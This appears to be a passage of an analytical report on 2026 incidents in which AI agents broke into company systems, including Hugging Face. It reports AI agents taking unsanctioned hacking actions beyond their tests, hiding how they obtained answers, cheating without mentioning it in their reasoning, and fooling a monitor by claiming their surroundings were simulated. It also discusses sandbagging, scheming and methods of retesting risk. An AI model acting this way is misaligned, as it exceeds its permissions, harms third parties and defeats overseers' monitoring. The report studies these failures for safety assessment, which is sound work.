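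OpenAI's claim about monitoring is less convincing. The company says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch a new one. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, as the alarm in June showed.

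The repair in early July is evidence that such failures are not easy to correct. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing, and the agents found new ones within about a day. The staff in charge did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating, so they repaired the damage without dealing with its cause. The larger changes after the break-in, including new limits on internet access and more monitoring, may work better.

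Much of the disagreement disappears once untreated risk is separated from residual risk. The incidents are evidence that the untreated risk of harmful, unsanctioned action is real, which counts against the view that AI systems would simply do as their developers intended. They do not settle whether the residual risk of catastrophe was large, because small break-ins would be likely whether much more capable agents could one day take control or agents would just keep pursuing high test scores while companies kept improving security.

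For the same reason, the incidents do not settle the forecast suggested earlier that investigators would show that a widely used model had been hiding an aim from its developers. An internal prototype, rather than a widely used model, led the attack on Hugging Face, and its agents were trying to hide how they had obtained an answer. Counting 2026 as either a success or a failure for that forecast would require changing its wording.

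### Who finds the incidents and who reports them

People who call the failures "visible" are judging from the ones that somebody saw. The delays before developers knew what had happened are a better test:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | How it found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | 20 July | While investigating a different alarm |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
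| Gemini's three break-ins | May | End of July | Irregular told Google |
| Purchase from a stranger's wallet | 26 June | September | OpenAI's later investigation |

Most of these delays lasted weeks or months, time that an agent trying to do lasting harm could use. One discovery often led to another. If the test environment had caught OpenAI's agents, Anthropic might not have looked through its records that month.

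Companies also choose what to publish. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* notes that Google confirmed the break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google had told the affected companies but saw no need for a public announcement, because there had been no damage and its safety checks had worked. If every company followed that rule, the public would hear mainly about models that kept going and would underestimate how often models stop themselves. Fear of lawsuits and embarrassment has the opposite effect, because it gives companies a reason not to disclose the worst cases. Nobody can correct a count of published incidents without knowing which effect is larger.

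Published counts of AI incidents in 2026 differ enormously. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI's incident page listed 19 cases in October. In November California sued the company, and YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state alleges more than 80 losses of control in testing. According to Inc. Russia, most of those episodes had not been public before, and OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. These figures need not conflict, because an "incident" may be anything from a suspicious log entry to a stolen database. A company that monitors its agents closely will also find more incidents than a careless one, and may look worse as a result.

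Outside investigators reduce this bias but don't remove it. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computer access, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from its report. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting decisions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

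The limits on METR's questions matter more for judging a safe transition. The agreement did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. Answering the second question would help show whether the modest harm was luck, but METR could not run the main model involved to find out. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the main model involved, interview staff and search the training data.

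OpenAI has since announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Transluce and two other groups access to its internal systems. If such groups search the same records independently of the company, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate roughly how many incidents both have missed. Suppose the company finds 30 incidents and outsiders find 20, with 10 on both lists. The company found half of the outsiders' incidents, so its 30 are probably about half of a total of 60. The two lists together contain 40, leaving about 20 that nobody has found. Incidents that agents concealed well would tend to be missing from both lists, so the real number of missed incidents would probably be higher.

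## Testing AI systems again after the outcome is known

Engineers can rerun an AI model, which historians can't do with an event like the Cuban missile crisis. If a company keeps the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and a log of everything the model read and wrote, engineers can restart a copy from any point in the log. The copy chooses its words partly at random, so it may do something different each time.

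In one of the break-ins of 2026, an experimental model attacked a company's systems, recognised that the company was real, and stopped. Anthropic later restarted the model from the moment of recognition and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original stop may have been lucky.

The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. Once a model has reasoned its way into continuing, it may keep going indefinitely.

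Anthropic was asking how lucky one escape was. Asking the same about a whole transition is an inference from this work and from research that mostly had other purposes. Four kinds of test look useful:

| Test | What goes in | What testers measure | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model again | The same data and methods, with new random choices | How many of the new models misbehave | Luck from a reliably safe process |
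| Remove a safeguard | The same model, with and without it | The failure rate in each condition | Low risk from effective precaution |
| Re-examine weights and logs | The saved model, its records and newer tools | Missed incidents, hidden aims, and how often replays end differently | Luck from reliably good behaviour |
| Read documents from before the release | Safety arguments, risk reports and test results | Whether the decision fitted the evidence | A sound decision from a reckless one that turned out well |

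### Training the model again

Training involves many random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed sets these choices, so changing the seed produces a different model from the same data and methods. If a company's model turned out to be safe, researchers could train 100 more with new seeds and count how many were misaligned.

Researchers would also have to apply the company's pre-release tests to the new models. Suppose 20 of 100 new models are misaligned. If the tests catch 19 of them, only one of the 81 models that pass is misaligned, or about 1%, so the company's precautions were effective. If the tests catch only four, 16 of the 96 models that pass are misaligned, or about 17%, and the company was lucky to release an aligned one.

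If none of the 100 systems is misaligned, the process is probably reliable, but the result doesn't show why, because all of them had the same safety training. To find out whether that training mattered, researchers would need to train a second batch without it.

The best evidence on how much chance matters comes from small models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with 25 collections of text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict words. For each collection they took models from three pretraining runs, then gave each of these the same safety training twice with different seeds. They tested the resulting 150 models on harmful requests in disguises meant to get past that training. The models differed in how often they failed to refuse, and the variation had three sources:

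| Source of the variation | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of pretraining text | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Seed of the safety training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

About half the variation came from chance, though the ranges are wide. In this experiment, researchers who repeated only the safety training to save money would have seen 19 of the 51 points due to chance, or a little over a third.

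Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice on their own computers, using its original seed. The new models failed on much the same requests as the original, but the overlap was hardly greater than between models trained with different seeds. Small irregularities in how the chips compute were enough to produce a different model. So even a company that saved every seed and every line of code might not be able to recreate its model by training it again, which is a good reason to keep the weights.

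Research on "emergent misalignment" comes closer to testing for harmful aims than refusal tests do. In these experiments, researchers train a finished model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, and it begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated this experiment with two random seeds on openly available models. Among 11 of them, two became misaligned with both seeds, three gave inconsistent results and six showed no consistent effect.

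Calling the results "inconsistent" may exaggerate the role of chance. One of the three models, Llama-3.1-70B, lost 0.99 points on an alignment score with one seed and 2.06 with the other. The first result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and the second passed it easily, but the score fell both times.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found a similar spread in stereotyping. Training a model to answer in a certain style increased its stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three different seeds. The largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest, so a single run would have given an unreliable estimate of the effect.

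*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight models on 13 sets of examples and found that some models were much more susceptible than others, with no clear relation to size. It did not repeat the 104 combinations with new seeds, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Factors other than the seed could also have changed the outcome. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that switching the training examples from advice format to code format, or the reverse, made misalignment much less common, even though the content stayed the same. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. The apparent cure depended largely on the length of the answers, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. By contrast, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that different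 learning schedules made little difference.

A developer could have chosen a harmless format by luck. Rerunning with new random seeds would not reveal this, because every rerun would use the same format. Researchers would also have to vary the choices that nobody thought about at the time.

All this evidence comes from models far weaker than those in a transition would be. In the misalignment experiments, researchers also caused the problem deliberately, so applying the results to misalignment that arises by itself requires a further inference. Retraining a leading model many times would also be enormously expensive, and even 29 retrainings without misalignment would favour "never misaligned" over "misaligned one time in ten" by only about 20 to 1.

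### Running the model without its safeguards

Removing a safeguard is cheaper, because testers can use the model they already have. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Failures without the safeguard | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Rare | Rare |
| Effective precaution | Common | Rare |
| Luck | Common | Common |

In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of the first kind. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI switched off the filters meant to block hacking and gave OpenAI's models a simulated security exercise. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to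 state exactly what was in scope.

These figures are evidence against low risk for this kind of harm, at least under test conditions. Testers would have to repeat the same test with the filters on to tell effective precaution from luck. If Astra's rate then fell to 0.3%, the filters would explain a harmless record, but if it stayed at 25%, the explanation would be other defences or luck. AISI says that OpenAI's usual safeguards are designed to block such behaviour, but that developers may also need to isolate and monitor the model.

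Anthropic tested several safeguards separately by running them on the logs of three break-ins by its models. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three. A safeguard in its programming product would have stopped 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the experimental model. Anthropic had not built either safeguard for this kind of failure, so these results are better evidence than those from OpenAI's test, which used monitors it had improved after the Hugging Face attack.

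Another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, flagged about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, but about 50% when the reasoning was hidden. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor therefore gave less protection when it had more information, though people reviewing a safe transition might assume the opposite.

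Testers can't switch off a precaution that is part of training, but they can train a version of the model without it, or with the fault it is meant to prevent. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its models in it, none of which attacked. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged cheating, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. This suggests that keeping opportunities to cheat out of training is a useful precaution. But 38% probably overstates the risk without that precaution, since a developer who took no special care would be unlikely to encourage cheating deliberately.

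The choice of test can reverse a comparison between two models. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office work, GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. In AISI's exercise, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results may be correct, so a reviewer would need to know which test conditions were more like how people used the models during the transition.

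### Saved weights and logs

Researchers can retest an old AI system only if someone has preserved it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", as quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

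According to *Model weight preservation*, Anthropic's motives for the promise included the welfare of the models, keeping options open, and the misbehavior of some models in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retiring a model. Anthropic did not make the promise so that people could judge past risks, but it is easy to infer that the saved weights could be used to find out how risky a transition had been.

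The promise has gaps as a basis for retesting. It might not cover a half-trained version that a company tested once and discarded. This matters because one of Anthropic's own break-ins involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The promise covers weights, but replaying an incident also requires the log. It would also lapse if the company failed, which might be just when people wanted to know what had happened.

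Logs have already helped Anthropic find incidents in past tests. It first searched about 141,000 logs and found three incidents, but it had missed some logs from tests that also had internet access. In August 2026, it found a fourth incident in those logs, seven months after it happened. Without the logs, that test would have counted as safe. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million logs, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

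Anthropic also changed its verdict after rereading the logs. In July it had mainly blamed the set-up of the tests, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly stated that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, which counts against the view that the model made an honest mistake.

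The company also used tools meant to interpret the activity inside a model, including one that turns this activity into sentences. Mythos 5 had referred to its surroundings as simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of these the tool produced a description indicating that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up.

Better tools may not work equally well on every old model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested a method that finds and removes a pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment. Removing a model's own pattern made it misbehave less, but removing a pattern taken from another misaligned version of the same model made it misbehave more. Similarly, a tool perfected on systems from 2035 could give misleading results on those from 2026.

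Logs are also limited because a model's written reasoning can omit what it did. AISI has found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models often did not mention this in their reasoning, so an investigator who read only the reasoning would miss such cases. OpenAI likewise says in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that it needs ways to check a model beyond reading its reasoning.

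### Documents written before the release

A safety case would be the fullest record of what a company knew before a release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use them. They are meant to support a decision before it is made, and the idea that they could also be used to judge it afterwards is this report's inference.

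Safety cases can be tested again after the outcome is known because a reader can check each step of the argument. Suppose a company argues in its safety case that a model will attempt sabotage in at most one task in 10,000, and that a monitor will catch 95% of attempts. The expected rate of undetected sabotage is then at most one in 200,000 tasks. Years later, researchers replay the logs and find that the monitor caught only half the attempts. That raises the figure to one in 20,000, ten times what the company thought. The company's decision may still have been reasonable given the evidence it had.

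Companies have begun to publish dated statements that could serve a similar purpose. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI also said its safeguards had to cover both people misusing the model and the model acting without authorisation. If Astra proves harmless, OpenAI won't be able to claim that it knew this all along. Critics will be able to check whether the safeguards it called necessary were in place on the day of release.

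"Cannot rule out" is vague, though, because it could describe a probability of 2% or 60%. A number would leave less room for argument, as it does with forecasters. Companies also write these documents themselves, often to meet legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a framework tied to Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has one for the Californian law. Someone judging the outcome later can use such a framework to check whether a company followed its own procedures, but not whether the procedures were good.

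The more serious weakness is that a company may have known very little. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not warn it of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that an earlier model's most worrying behaviour had appeared only in later internal use. A company can honestly report a low risk and be wrong. Documents are therefore evidence about how risky the system seemed given what the company knew, while replays and retraining are evidence about the actual chance of a bad outcome.

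### When a model recognises the test

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results on GPT-6 Astra. A model may behave differently if it detects signs that it is in a simulation.

A model can behave worse when it suspects a test, although people usually worry that it will behave better. Anthropic built simulated versions of its incidents and found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, 31% with Claude Opus 5 and 33% with Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that its situation was fake in some way. That belief was correct, so it is hard to say how the models would have behaved outside the simulation.

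In an invented example, a model does something harmful in 30% of runs when it thinks it is in a simulation and in 1% when it thinks the situation is real. If it suspects a simulation in 90% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of about 27%. If it suspects one in only 5% of its real work, its failure rate there is about 2.5%. Testers who assumed that the rate they measured also held in real work would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 11. They would underestimate the risk from a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

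Replaying real logs helps because most of what the model sees is genuine. Testers can also change what the model believes and observe the effect. When Anthropic began the experimental model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed off every time. It never did so when the statement was that the situation was simulated. The 5.5% figure from the unedited replays therefore depends heavily on what the model believed at that moment, and so would any estimate of how lucky the escape was.

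Simulations also leave things out. AISI built a model of a well-defended company network for a different test, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists how it was unrealistic. The network was small, with no real users. It had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, which made an attack easier than it might be in a real company. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI noted that larger budgets or a human guide might have improved the models' results, and a reviewer can't assume that errors in opposite directions cancel out.

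### What nobody can run again

Even a perfect test of the models would leave out most of the transition. The transition's outcome may also depend on which company is ahead, whether a government intervenes, and whether an engineer who sees a strange log entry investigates it. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff looked into an alarm and decided to let the hacking test continue. Engineers can't replay that decision, although they can rerun the agents' side of the episode thousands of times.

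The estimate therefore still depends on a judgement about people. Suppose retraining showed that one model in 50 would have tried to seize control. The residual risk was 1% if people would have stopped half of these attempts, and 0.02% if they would have stopped 99% of them. No test on the models can narrow that fifty-fold range. Historians have the same difficulty in judging what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

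A system that hid its aims during the transition could also hide them afterwards. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) uses "scheming" for AI systems that covertly pursue misaligned goals while hiding their true abilities and objectives. If such a system had not yet found a good opportunity to act, the transition would look safe, and so might the results of retraining, replays and simulations.

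In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants, and found no confirmed cases. However, two of the models often refused some of the work, and a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it. The result is good news about these models in this setting, but much weaker evidence that none of them would ever sabotage safety research.

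Later investigators have one advantage, which is that a saved model can't prepare for tools that researchers invent after its training. They lose some of this advantage if they rely on newer AI systems to read the logs, as Anthropic relied on Claude to read its 9.2 million. Those newer systems might share the older model's blind spots or its aims.

Researchers can measure how well a detection tool works by trying it on models they have trained to hide something. AISI did this to compare ten ways of detecting models that pretend to be less capable than they are. If a tool catches 60% of such models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result is 2.5 times as likely (1/0.4) from a model that hides nothing as from one that hides something. But a system far more capable than people would probably be better at hiding than any model researchers train for these tests. If the tool would catch 10%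 of systems like that, a clean result would be only 1.1 times as likely if nothing were hidden.
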